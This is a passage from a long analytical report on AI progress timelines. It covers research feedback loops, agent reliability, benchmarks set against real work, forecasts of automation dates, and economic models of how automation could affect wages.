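A loop below the threshold can still speed up progress a great deal. If its strength is s, any improvement that comes from hiring or extra compute leads to a second improvement s times as large as the first, then a third s² times as large as the first, and so on. The total is 1/(1 − s) times the original improvement, so a strength of 0.5 eventually doubles the pace of software progress and keeps it there, as long as staff and compute keep growing at their old rates. METR's doubling at Anthropic could therefore come from a loop with half the strength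 required to sustain itself.

*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) draws a similar distinction with a different model. In that model, rapid progress can occur without self-amplification, and a developer can cross the threshold for self-amplification before any acceleration is visible.

One reason to think the loop will soon sustain itself is that it is getting stronger. When Anthropic compared its models with its researchers at choosing the next step in a research project, Claude models from 2025 chose better than the researchers half of the time, and Mythos Preview did so 64% of the time. OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research compute used to run AI for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months. The threshold also falls to about 7% a point if r is 2.1 instead of 1, and the estimate of 9% already exceeds that.

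Better AI also earns revenue, which buys more compute and data, and this could help AI progress pass the threshold. In 2026, Tom Davidson, who built an early formal model of how AI might take off, and three colleagues analysed several loops together. They found that the loops can reinforce one another, so the system can pass the threshold even if no single loop does. Cunningham and colleagues expect the loops that run through the wider economy to be slower, since building data centres takes longer than changing software.

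Other writers extrapolate from the automation of AI research. thezvi thinks a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away, and quotes Benjamin Todd's projection that Claude will lead Anthropic's internal research by mid-2027. Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* predicts that within a year or two each leading developer's effective workforce will grow from thousands to hundreds of thousands, most of them AI systems. But a hundred times as many researchers would not make research a hundred times faster. Greenblatt points out that adding workers helps much less than speeding up the existing ones, and that the added workers would all compete for the same compute.

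METR saw no evidence of bottlenecks that would stop further progress at Anthropic over the next 12 months, but it isn't confident in that conclusion, and its view of the possible bottlenecks changed several times during the assessment. In a separate note, METR (2026) published the views of two of the paper's authors, who can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration. They are least sure how better models affect the rate of software progress.

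On present evidence, the feedback loop is probably strong but below the threshold. That judgement depends heavily on r and on surveys whose results could be off by a factor of two or more. Even if progress accelerates, AI might get much better at improving software but not at other jobs.

Anthropic could measure the most uncertain link directly with an experiment. It would randomly give some research teams its newest model and others an older one that scores five points lower, with equal staff and compute. If r is 1, the teams with the newer model would have to get about twice as much research done (1.15^5 = 2.0) for the loop to sustain itself. Developers could narrow the range for r by publishing how fast their software efficiency is growing and how they divide research spending between staff, experiments and running AI agents. Cunningham and colleagues found no public data on spending to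 run AI agents.

Without such an experiment, outsiders can watch what happens once staff and research compute stop accelerating and grow at a steady rate. A loop with a constant strength of 0.5 would then leave Anthropic near its present 29 points a year. A self-sustaining loop would push the rate higher each year, even if staff and compute stopped growing.

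## From benchmark scores to replacing human work

Faster AI progress brings the replacement of workers closer only if AI is improving at the work people are paid to do. Benchmark scores are indirect evidence of that. Test designers need every model to start from the same point and the results to be markable at reasonable cost, so they write a complete brief, supply the files and pick problems with a recognisable right answer.

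Jobs rarely come in that form. Lee points out that tasks at work often depend on other tasks, that it can be unclear what needs doing, and that people may disagree afterwards about whether the result is good. Goals can also shift. An accountant closing the yearly books may know that one supplier always bills late and that the finance director distrusts a certain spreadsheet. She learned this over months, and it isn't in any brief. A test that gives every model a complete brief can't show whether a model would have learned such things.

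In *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, Brand and Burnham (2026) reviewed three tests of paid digital work outside programming. They expect progress on these tests to correlate with real usefulness. But the tasks are well defined and relatively self-contained, so even high scores wouldn't mean that AI could take over whole professions.

### Reliability over many steps

Suppose a job has ten steps and a mistake in any of them spoils the result. An agent that gets each step right 80% of the time, independently, finishes the job correctly 0.8^10, or 11%, of the time. At 99% per step, it succeeds 90% of the time. To succeed as often on a job of a hundred steps, it would need 99.9% per step. An agent that scores 80% on a test of single steps may therefore be useless on its own, and most of the improvement an employer would notice comes after test scores are already close to 100%.

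This calculation assumes that nobody notices a mistake before the end. Suppose instead that the agent notices a fraction d of its mistakes and redoes those steps, with the same chance p of success each time. Its chance of eventually getting a step right rises from p to

p / (1 − (1 − p)d)

| Share of mistakes noticed | One step right | All ten steps right |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 11% |
| Half | 89% | 31% |
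| 90% | 98% | 78% |
| All | 100% | 100% |

An agent that catches its mistakes can do a long job even if it makes many. Programming suits such an agent because running the code exposes a lot of errors within seconds. A misleading clause in a contract produces no error message, and the client may discover it years later. This is one reason progress in software may not carry over to law.

Redoing a step doesn't help if the agent fails for the same reason every time, or if the mistake can't be undone, such as emailing the wrong customer. But the simple calculation is too pessimistic when mistakes cluster in the same jobs. An agent that gets every step right in four jobs out of five, and every step wrong in the other, also has an 80% success rate per step, but it finishes 80% of the jobs.

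People can also catch the mistakes. OpenAI reported in September 2026 that people had intervened at least once in over half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks its agents had completed successfully in the previous six months. Those agents saved researchers time but couldn't have replaced them.

### What agents finish at OpenAI

OpenAI's figures come from real work that its researchers gave to agents. For the September report, an AI classifier judged whether the agent had succeeded and estimated how long a person would have needed. OpenAI left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain.

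OpenAI's November report estimates how often agents succeeded on their own. The rate rose from 23% to 46% on two-to-four-hour tasks between March and October, and from 13% to 35% on four-to-eight-hour tasks. It varied widely with the kind of work. The table adds figures from TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* and from a Russian news article, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). Some categories are broader than others and may overlap.

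| Kind of work | Success without help |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Communication | 69% |
| Analysis | 58% |
| Building research infrastructure | 43% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments for training and evaluation | 29% |
| Writing the software that runs finished models | 25% |

The lowest figure is for programming, which, judging by benchmarks, is one of AI's strengths. This may be because the new code has to fit into a large system that the staff know better than the agent does.

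OpenAI warned that part of the rise may come from changes in what researchers delegate, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan* (2026). For example, if agents succeed at 79% of monitoring tasks and 25% of coding tasks, and researchers delegate only these two kinds, raising the share of monitoring from 20% to 40% would lift the overall success rate from 36% to 47% even if the agents didn't improve.

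OpenAI's September report suggests that some of this happened. Researchers' use of agents for technical help and monitoring, the two kinds of work agents do best, had grown notably since January. But researchers had also begun to delegate longer and more ambitious tasks, which would lower the success rate. OpenAI could separate these effects by giving each new model the same sample of old requests.

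Researchers still supply most of the ideas. Infobae reports that the pre-training researchers credited people with all the central ideas they named for GPT-6 Astra. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released on the same day as the November report, they said they worked out some ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and one credited it with key insights. Researchers in post-training and safety monitoring credited people with every idea they named for both models. Staff also complained that agents lack research taste, and METR found something similar when it asked models to design evaluations. One researcher had no confidence that people would keep their advantage for long.

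Even so, staff value the agents highly. In one internal poll, 27 of 28 researchers said they would rather work with the newest internal model than with a mid-career engineer and a model from 2024. In a survey of 101 staff, the median respondent said they would give up 40% of the team's headcount to keep the agents for three months. Taken literally, this means 60 people with agents are worth at least 100 without, so the agents make each person about 1.7 times as productive. But the answers are hypothetical, and METR's trials showed that programmers can badly misjudge how AI affects their speed.

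The median researcher used $2,400 worth of agent time a day in October at list prices, which comes to $600,000 over 250 working days. OpenAI's own costs are presumably lower, but it also pays the researchers' salaries. For now it is using this money to get more research done, and the figures don't show whether agents could do the same research more cheaply than people.

### Freelance projects and professional tasks

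Two tests get closer to paid work outside AI laboratories. The Remote Labor Index consists of 240 real freelance projects in 23 fields, including architecture, video animation and data analysis. Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index* puts the work at more than 6,000 professional hours, an average of at least 25 hours a project. An agent must complete each project from start to finish. Human evaluators then compare its work with a paid professional's, and the automation rate is the share of projects on which they judge the agent's work at least as good. The Center for AI Safety, one of the test's two developers, describes the standard in *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* as work that a paying client would accept.

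The best automation rate rose from 2.5% at the launch in October 2025 to 16.1% in July 2026, or from 6 to about 39 of 240 projects, according to Clark (2026) in *Import AI 464*. Claude Fable 5 set the July record. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* puts Claude Opus 4.8 next at 8.3%, followed by GPT-5.5 at 6.3%.

The share of projects completed rose more than sixfold in nine months, from 2.5% to 16.1%, but reaching 90% could well take much more improvement than that rise did. If an average project had ten parts that all had to be acceptable, a rate of 2.5% would correspond to 69% success on each part, and 16.1% to 83%. The error rate per part would have fallen by a little less than half. To complete 90% of the projects, an agent would need 99% success on each part, which means cutting its remaining errors to about a sixteenth. Real projects don't divide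 so neatly, so these figures are only a rough guide.

Models do far better on GDPval, OpenAI's test of professional tasks. It has 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations in nine sectors of the American economy. The tasks ask for documents, spreadsheets, presentations and similar products, so most are smaller than a freelance animation project. According to Epoch AI, a specialist in the field ranks two unlabelled pieces of work, one by a model and one by a human expert. In updated results, the best model won or tied about 74% of these comparisons.

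A 74% rate in these comparisons doesn't mean that the model can do 74% of the occupations' work. Two equally good experts would each win half of their comparisons, so graders tend to prefer the work of a model that scores above 50%. But the rate measures how often a model loses, not how badly. A consultant whose reports are slightly better than a colleague's nine times out of ten, but contain an invented sales figure the tenth time, will lose most of their clients.

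Current rankings are even weaker evidence about replacement. Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Leaderboard* ranks models on an adapted version of the test, using Elo ratings like those of chess players. Claude Opus 5.5 leads with 1,866, ahead of Meta's Muse Wonder Full with 1,857 and Kimi K3.1 Pro with 1,856. On the usual Elo scale, a lead of ten points means winning about 51% of comparisons, so the three are practically level. The ratings are relative to another model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, which is fixed at 1,600, so they don't measure how any model compares with a professional.

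A newer model can also do worse at this work while improving elsewhere. GPT-6 Astra set a record on the ECI, but Artificial Analysis (2026) found that it scored about 45 Elo points below its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on an earlier version of the adapted test, equivalent to losing about 56% of comparisons. Astra took 24 turns per task, compared with 45 for GPT-5.6 Sol, so it may have stopped too early. On a test of reasoning about professional documents, Astra did better than its predecessor but met every criterion in 31% of attempts.

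There is good evidence that AI's gains extend well beyond programming. In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026), experienced workers gave more than 60,000 evaluations of AI's performance on over 6,000 text-based job tasks. The study found broad, continuous improvement and little sign of sudden jumps in narrow groups of tasks. However, it included only tasks that a language model can attempt in text, so the results can't show how much of a whole job AI could take over.

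### How far benchmarks run ahead of real work

In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, Naam tries to quantify the gap between tests and work by comparing 80% horizons. For real research tasks, he gets about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. Google published a chart similar to OpenAI's with its Gemini 4 Argon model, but it covers only one period. Naam then estimates a benchmark horizon from the models' ECI scores, using the rule that five points correspond to one doubling of the horizon.

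The benchmark horizon comes out 33 times as long as OpenAI's real one and 41 times as long as Google's, which implies benchmark horizons of about 8.8 hours for OpenAI and 6.2 hours for Google. Naam also says the gap is widening, because OpenAI's real horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than METR's extrapolated trend predicts.

Naam's comparison uses the same success rate on both sides, but the hours may not mean the same thing. METR's hours are for newcomers to a project, and Naam acknowledges that an expert who knows the field might be up to ten times as fast. OpenAI's times are estimates of how long a human would take, but it is unclear how well that human knows the project. If they describe OpenAI's own experts and the full factor of ten applies, the gaps of 33 and 41 shrink to 3.3 and 4.1. The difference would still matter to anyone asking when AI could replace those experts,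 because they would need to convert METR's hours into expert hours.

The benchmark side is also partly an extrapolation. On METR's chart, Claude Mythos Preview has an 80% horizon of about four hours. Comparing that measurement with the same two workplace figures gives gaps of 15 and 27. These gaps are probably too low for autumn 2026, since the newest models are stronger than Mythos Preview.

The tasks differ more than the way they are timed. METR's tasks have solutions, but a researcher may ask for something ambiguous or impossible, or the agent's tools may break. Even a few such requests greatly shorten the 80% horizon. If 10% of requests can't be completed, an agent must succeed at 89% of the others to reach 80% overall. On the S-shaped curve used earlier, with a steepness of 0.6, that horizon becomes 2.2 times shorter. If 15% can't be completed, it becomes five times shorter, and above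 20% no task is short enough for the agent to reach 80%.

Naam raised OpenAI's figure to allow for such requests and for tool errors. He says the uncertainty in this adjustment doesn't change his overall conclusions much, though it could change the size of the gap considerably. His evidence that benchmark horizons overstate what AI does at work is convincing, but the factor of 33 is only a rough estimate.

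Agents with a 16-minute horizon can still finish some much longer tasks. OpenAI's agents finish 46% of tasks that take two to four hours. If they had an independent 80% chance of completing each 16-minute step, they would finish only 11% of tasks with ten such steps, which take two hours and 40 minutes. Either they correct many of their own mistakes, or their failures must be concentrated in certain tasks.

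OpenAI's published success rates also allow a rough check on whether the gap is widening. For each month, the table uses an S-shaped curve fitted through the two success rates, treating two-to-four-hour tasks as 2.8 hours long and four-to-eight-hour tasks as 5.7 hours long.

| Success rate | Horizon in March | Horizon in October | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes | 5 months |
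| 80% | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 19 months |

On this reading, agents became much better at long tasks without becoming much more dependable at short ones. The 50% horizon grew slightly more slowly than METR's latest trend of one doubling every 3.6 months, but the 80% horizon fell far behind its benchmark trend of one doubling every 4.2 months.

The 80% row is shaky because it extends a curve from tasks of several hours down to tasks of a few minutes. If one request in ten is hopeless, excluding those requests cuts the doubling time from 19 months to about nine. The change in what researchers delegate could distort all of these figures. Still, the calculation supports Naam's claim that the gap is widening at 80% success, and it shows he would have found a much weaker effect at 50%.

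Whether the gap is widening matters more than its present size. If time horizons on the benchmark and on real work grow equally fast, a 33-fold gap is a lag of about five doublings (2^5 = 32). With a doubling time of 4.2 months, AI would reach any given horizon on real work about 21 months after reaching it on the benchmark. With METR's doubling time of 3.6 months, the lag would be about 18 months. Naam himself notes that even a 100-fold gap is only seven doublings.

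If the gap widens, the delay is not fixed. The table shows how long agents would take to go from 16-minute tasks to 160-hour tasks, a month of full-time work, at 80% success. The benchmark horizon, starting at 8.8 hours and doubling every 4.2 months, would reach 160 hours in about a year and a half.

| Doubling time on real work | Time to reach 160 hours | Delay behind the benchmark |
|---|---|---|
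| 4.2 months (constant gap) | 3.2 years | 1.8 years |
| 9 months | 6.9 years | 5.5 years |
| 19 months | 14.6 years | 13.1 years |

Seven months of data from one company are too little to choose between these rows, and a better way of making agents reliable could move progress from the last row to the first. The required success rate matters as much. If the 50% horizon on real work keeps doubling every five months, it will reach 160 hours, about a month of full-time work, in about 2.6 years. A firm that keeps people to check and repair the work could then give agents month-long projects, years before a firm that wanted to manage without those people could do so.

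## How forecasters turn the trends into dates

The range of 5 to 20 years comes from Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks. According to Analytics India Magazine, he changed his estimate of when AI would overtake human intelligence from 30 to 50 years to 5 to 20 years in early 2023, shortly before he left Google. The Asia Business Daily's *There Is a 50% Chance That AI Surpassing Humans Will Seize Control* quotes him as giving the new range a probability of only 50%.

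Hinton has since brought the date closer. Fortune reports that he told CBS human-level AI could arrive in 10 years or less, and the Hindi newspaper Amar Ujala (2026) reports that in November 2026 he gave a range of 3 to 10 years. His original range, counted from 2023, was 2028 to 2043. The new one is late 2029 to late 2036, so the latest date is now about seven years earlier and the earliest date is slightly later. *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026) adds that Hinton now thinks superintelligence is closer than he ever believed.

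These are one expert's judgements about when AI will be smarter than people, which isn't quite the same as when it could do their jobs. Other forecasters have tried to calculate a date.

### Extending the time horizon

The simplest calculation extends METR's time horizon until it reaches some length that seems long enough:

months needed = doubling time × log₂(required length / present length)

Claude Mythos Preview, announced in April 2026, had a 50% horizon of at least 16 hours. A work-year of 2,000 hours is 125 times as long, or about seven doublings. Seven doublings take about two years at the 3.6 months per doubling that Kinniment and colleagues estimate, or about four years at the older rate of seven months. The table counts from April 2026, using an assumed 80% horizon of 4 hours at that date. Extending the same S-shaped curve gives a 99% horizon of about 10 minutes.

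| Work that AI must complete | Doubling every 3.6 months | Doubling every 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| One month (160 hours), 50% success | April 2027 | March 2028 |
| One year (2,000 hours), 50% success | May 2028 | May 2030 |
| Five years (10,000 hours), 50% success | January 2029 | September 2031 |
| One year, 80% success | December 2028 | July 2031 |
| One year, 99% success | May 2030 | March 2034 |

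Requiring 99% success instead of 50% delays the date more than requiring five years of work instead of one. The last row is also the least certain because it relies on a part of the curve where METR has little data.

The starting point affects the dates much less. Naam cites an estimate by Benjamin Todd that the best available models can now complete tasks of 30 to 40 hours. If 35 hours is the 50% horizon in November 2026, the one-year milestone falls in August 2028 or April 2030, within a few months of the dates in the table. METR's March analysis found that errors in the human completion times might make the newest 50% horizons about 30% too high, although the figure could be from 0% to 60%. Even a 60% cut would delay the milestone by only 1.3 doublings, or about five months at the faster rate.

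Starting from the horizon on real work changes the date far more. The previous section put the 80% horizon on OpenAI's own research tasks at about 16 minutes in October. It would have to double 12.9 times to reach a work-year. That would happen in 2031 if it doubled every 4.2 months, in 2036 if every nine months, and in 2047 if every 19 months, the three rates that section considered.

It is also unclear what horizon length forecasters should extrapolate to. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, doubt that any finite horizon corresponds to fully automated programming. An agent that can manage a one-year project may already have most of the skills it needs for a ten-year project, in which case each doubling of the horizon would be easier than the last. If every doubling took 10% less time than the one before, starting at 3.6 months, seven doublings would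 take 19 months instead of 25, and the horizon would become infinite after 36 months. Forecasters disagree about whether doublings will speed up like this, and past data can't settle the question. The forum post *METR Time Horizons* predicts that growth will slow in 2026 or 2027 but still gives a median of three years to AGI, or about 2029 counting from early 2026.

### Comparing compute with the brain

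In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, asked how much compute it would take to train "transformative AI", meaning AI that changes the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did, and when a developer could afford that much. She was trying to avoid using test scores.

She used biology to set a range of possible answers, from about 10^24 operations, the computation a human brain performs between birth and adulthood, to about 10^41, the computation performed by all the nervous systems in the history of evolution. She gave most weight to estimates in between, for which she assumed a neural network that computes about as much per second as a brain and used scaling laws to work out how much training it would need.

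To turn the number of operations into a date, Cotra assumed that the price of computation would halve every 2.5 years and that better algorithms would halve the compute needed every two to three years. She also assumed that the largest training budget would reach $1 billion in 2025 and then double every two years. The resulting median date was about 2050.

Cotra's assumptions about growth turned out to be much too cautious. They imply that effective compute grows about 2.5-fold a year after 2025, but the trends described earlier give about 15-fold, which is three times as fast on a logarithmic scale. In 2022 she moved her own median to 2040. The low end of the biological comparison also proved too low, because Grok 4 used about 500 times as much compute as a human brain uses while growing up and did not transform the world. The range covers 17 orders of magnitude, which would take more than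 14 years to cross even at 15-fold yearly growth.

### Simulating AI research

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, models the research process itself, including the help AI gives. The group became known for *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 in which AI takes over AI research and soon surpasses people at everything. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, by one of the scenario's co-authors, says Kokotajlo's median forecast had already slipped to 2028, other members' medians ran as late as the early 2030s, and the scenario was roughly an 80th-percentile fast case.

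AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), published in December 2025, predicted full automation of coding three to five years later than the group's previous model did, largely because the group now expected AI to speed up research less before that point. In April 2026 Kokotajlo moved his median for automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028, according to AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026).

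By August the group preferred to extrapolate how much AI speeds up programmers. A programmer who works twice as fast with AI has an uplift of 2, a gain of 1 over working without it. Kokotajlo estimated that this gain was doubling every five months, and that coding would be fully automated at an uplift of about 20, a gain of 19. Going from 1 to 19 takes 4.25 doublings, or 21 months, which puts full automation in May 2028.

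The forecast changed again after METR's report on Anthropic. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* on 10 November that a "Superhuman AI Researcher" would probably arrive in 2027. They define this as the point at which a company would rather have only AI researchers than the best human researchers without any AI. They also gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would exist before 2028. Both forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows development. Before the update, Lifland's median for the AI researcher was around 2030, and Kokotajlo gave it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

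They estimated that AI was making Anthropic's progress 1.7 times as fast, and then dated the AI researcher by several methods.

| Method | Date |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent improvement in "research taste", the skill of choosing good experiments | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the share of Anthropic's research that AI automates | late 2027 |
| Extend the growing speed-up per point on the capability index | July or December 2027 |
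| Extend the productivity gains that staff report | mid-2028 |
| Run the full model and keep only the runs that match a 1.7-fold speed-up | February 2027 |

The agreement is less impressive than it looks because every row relies on evidence from Anthropic, and three of the simple extrapolations depend on how one company's recent past is measured. Lifland and colleagues warn that the staff reports may be too optimistic. They also published quickly and accept that they may have made modelling errors, but think these are very unlikely to change the main conclusions.

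The February date is also doubtful because the model had treated such a large speed-up as very unlikely. Even Kokotajlo's settings, the most aggressive in the group, had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up of 1.7 or more by November. Suppose METR would report a figure this high 80% of the time if it were true and 15% of the time if the real speed-up were smaller. A forecaster who trusted the model completely would then raise the chance that the figure is right from 4% to only 18%. Lifland and colleagues conclude that the model was wrong, which is reasonable, but they haven't worked out why. Until they do, there is little reason to trust the dates it gives after they discard almost all of its runs. When they also required the runs to match a speed-up of only 1.2 in May 2026, the predicted date moved later.

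The blogger thezvi puts the chance of such an AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%, and would be surprised but not shocked if nothing close to it existed by the end of 2028. He thinks recent forecast revisions go in the right direction, though he worries that some people are overreacting. Many of the revisions look to him like corrections people should have made months ago.

### Asking many people

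Surveys and forecasting platforms give later dates than the AI Futures Project does. In the AI Impacts survey described earlier, the dates were 2042 for machines doing every task and 2098 for automating every occupation.

*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports forecasts that the Forecasting Research Institute collected in April and May 2026 from a panel of experts and a group of superforecasters, people with unusually good records at predicting events. To count as AGI, a system must outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree such a system exists before 2100. If that happens, the median date is 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters. Because these dates are conditional, the experts' figures imply only a 40% chance by 2050, half of the 80%.

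In July, the median forecast on Metaculus, a website that combines volunteers' predictions, was August 2028 for "weakly general AI" and October 2032 for the "first general AI system". About 1,800 people forecast the first date and about 1,900 the second. Neither milestone requires AI to do anyone's job. The weaker one consists of a set of exams, a conversation test and a video game. The stronger one also requires a robot to assemble a model car, so its date is partly a forecast about robotics.

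| Forecast | Milestone | Made in | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues | AI researchers better than a human team, if nobody slows development | November 2026 | 2027 |
| Lifland and colleagues | All white-collar work, on the same condition | November 2026 | 35–65% before 2028 |
| Hinton | AI smarter than people | November 2026 | 2029 to 2036 |
| Metaculus | Exams, conversation and a video game | July 2026 | 2028 |
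| Metaculus | The same kind of tests, plus robotics | July 2026 | 2032 |
| AI Impacts | Every task, better and more cheaply | December 2024 | 2042 |
| AI Impacts | Every occupation automatable | December 2024 | 2098 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters | Top-tenth professional in all non-physical jobs, if reached before 2100 | April–May 2026 | 2047 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | The same | April–May 2026 | 2050 |
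| Cotra | Transformative AI | 2020, revised 2022 | about 2050, then 2040 |

### Why the dates run from 2027 to 2050

Disagreement about how strongly AI's help with research compounds accounts for about three years of the 23-year spread. Lifland's median for the same milestone moved from about 2030 to 2027, mainly because METR found a bigger speed-up than he expected. The researcher Ryan Greenblatt had also expected a smaller speed-up, of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, according to thezvi.

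Definitions account for a few more years. Cotra's rule of thumb is that a stricter definition can double or triple the time to a milestone. Doubling or tripling the three and a half years between now and mid-2030 gives a date between 2033 and 2037.

Bottlenecks probably account for most of the remaining 13 to 17 years. People who expect 2050 think that compute, data or the messiness of real jobs will hold AI back even after it does well on tests. Some evidence supports them. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on real tasks at Epoch AI. None met the institute's standard for an employee, not even the two with the highest scores on its capabilities index.

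This division is rough, and the three parts don't simply add up. If AI research compounds fast enough, the stricter milestones follow the easier ones within months, which is why Lifland and colleagues can put both close to 2027. Otherwise, the stricter milestones can come decades later. The experts also answered before METR published its report, so the gap may narrow in their next survey.

### How past forecasts have fared

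Nobody can yet check forecasts of when AI will replace human work, but forecasters' shorter-range predictions have mostly underestimated AI test scores, as they did with Chinchilla's result on MMLU. The Forecasting Research Institute says that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

Long-range dates have also tended to move closer. In AI Impacts' surveys, the forecast date for machines doing every task moved from 2060 in 2022 to 2047 in 2023 and 2042 in the latest survey. This pattern is a reason to treat the survey dates as somewhat late, because a forecaster who knows the next revision will probably move the date closer should move it now.

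Predictions about jobs have failed in the other direction, by expecting change too soon. In 2016 Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists, because deep learning would obviously outperform them within five years. Ten years later, hospitals still train and hire radiologists. Hinton was predicting how well software would read scans, which is only part of a radiologist's job.

*AI 2027* has a mixed record. In August 2026 its authors judged that events were moving at about 70% to 90% of the scenario's pace. The section on coding automation in early 2026 held up well, but China had not merged its AI projects as the scenario described, and AI was less prominent in public opinion than predicted. By November they calculated that AI's effect on research was five months ahead of the scenario. Naam measures task length and reaches the opposite verdict. The scenario had AI completing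 tasks of several months by now, which he says is more than 100 times too long for real work.

The AI Futures Project deserves credit for publishing its revisions in both directions. But it moved its dates later by years in December 2025 and earlier by years in November 2026, so a single new report can evidently affect the dates more than everything in the model, and the next revision could be just as large.

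### Why the chance per year may fall after 2030

A median date doesn't show how the probability is spread over time. If AI hasn't reached the required level by 2031, it may still not be close, because developers may by then be adding compute more slowly.

Nobody knows how much effective compute the level requires, so each further increase has some chance of being enough. Slower growth in effective compute therefore lowers the chance of reaching the level in a given year. Suppose, for illustration, that at today's pace AI has a 10% chance of reaching the level each year if it hasn't already. In the earlier calculation, a severe compute slowdown from 2030 cut the pace of progress to between 43% and 66% of today's. The table applies those cuts from the start of 2031.

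| Pace after 2030 | Chance by end of 2031 | Chance in 2032–2046 | Chance by end of 2046 | Chance by 2046 if not reached by 2031 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 41% | 47% | 88% | 79% |
| 66% of today's | 39% | 40% | 78% | 65% |
| 43% of today's | 37% | 31% | 68% | 49% |

The slowdown hardly affects the chance that AI reaches the level by 2031, but in the worst case it cuts the chance of reaching it in the following 15 years by a third. In that case, if AI had not reached the level by 2031, the odds of it doing so by 2046 would be only about even.

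The chance per year can also fall without any slowdown in inputs, because several years of failure suggest that the problem is harder than it looked. The yearly chance falls in Brendan Halstead's August forecast for automated coding, which gives a 60% chance by January 2030 and 80% by January 2035. If it hasn't already happened, that works out at about 24% a year until 2030 and 13% a year from then until 2035.

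The chance could stay high between 2031 and 2046 if AI earns enough money to pay for continued growth in compute, or if it does enough of the research to make up for slower compute growth with better algorithms. A long pause by developers or governments before 2031 would also move some of the earlier probability into those years.

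## What replacement within 5 or within 20 years would mean

If AI can do people's cognitive work by 2031, most of the people who do that work today will still be in mid-career. By 2046, about half of them will have retired. What happens to the rest depends largely on wages. Economists often study wages by treating a job as a bundle of tasks.

An accountant, for instance, enters invoices, looks for errors and explains the results to clients. If software enters the invoices, the accountant has more time for the other tasks. Clients need the whole service, so cheaper data entry makes a good explanation more valuable. Automation can therefore raise accountants' pay at first. But as software takes over more tasks, more accountants compete for the few left, and eventually their pay falls.

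### When labour stops being scarce

*Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) applies this idea to a whole economy. It splits all work into very small tasks and ranks them by how much compute a machine needs for each. Machines can already do the tasks that need the least compute, and they gradually move up the ranking. Machines and workers are interchangeable on any task a machine can do. But the economy needs every task, so plenty of one can't fully make up for a shortage of another.

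Let K be the amount of capital (machines, computers and buildings), L the amount of labour, and Φ the share of tasks that machines can do. Labour stops being scarce when

Φ = K / (K + L)

Below that level, each human task gets less labour than each machine task gets capital, so an extra worker is worth more than an extra machine. Above it, there are more workers than the human tasks need, so some have to do tasks that machines can also do, and competition pulls everyone's wage down to what a machine earns.

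In Korinek and Suh's example, the economy starts with 4.6 units of capital for each unit of labour, so wages reach this floor when machines can do 4.6/5.6, or 82%, of all tasks. New investment raises the threshold, so they describe the outcome as a race between automation and capital accumulation.

The simulations cover full automation in 5 years and in 20, the two ends of Hinton's original range, and two cases in which some tasks always need people. All four simulations start with machines able to do 61% of tasks and labour receiving 66% of income.

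| Scenario | Output | Wages | Labour's share of income |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machines take over 1% of the remaining tasks each year | grows about 2% a year | keep rising | falls slightly |
| Full automation in 20 years | growth eventually reaches 18% a year | rise slightly, then collapse before year 20 | under a fifth at the collapse, then towards zero |
| Full automation in 5 years | takes off sooner | collapse after about 3 years | the same, but sooner |
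| A burst of automation, then a long tail of hard tasks | slower growth after the burst | collapse, then recover from about year 9 | under a fifth while wages are at the floor |

With their parameters, the wage falls 64%, from about 1.40 units to 0.50. If the capital stock stayed fixed, this fall would take 2.7 years in the five-year scenario and 11 years in the 20-year one. New investment delays it by only a few months in the five-year simulation, to about three years. In the 20-year scenario, investors have much longer to build up capital and keep labour scarce.

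The 18% growth figure is only an illustration and assumes that each unit of capital produces half a unit of output a year. At 0.3 units, the same formula gives 8%. Wages are certain to collapse if human tasks have a maximum difficulty that machines eventually pass. Without such a maximum, wages can still collapse if automation outpaces investment, as it does in the burst scenario. *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024) also treats task difficulty and the speed of AI progress as the two factors that decide the outcome.

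Full automation in these scenarios covers every task people can do, not only cognitive work. If AI replaced office workers but not nurses or electricians, the closest scenario would be the burst followed by a long tail. In that scenario, wages eventually recover, but someone who was 57 at the start would be 66 before the recovery began.

The simulations also assume that one typical household owns all the capital and supplies all the labour. That household gets richer even as wages collapse, but a real family that lives on wages and owns no shares wouldn't.

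### How low wages could go

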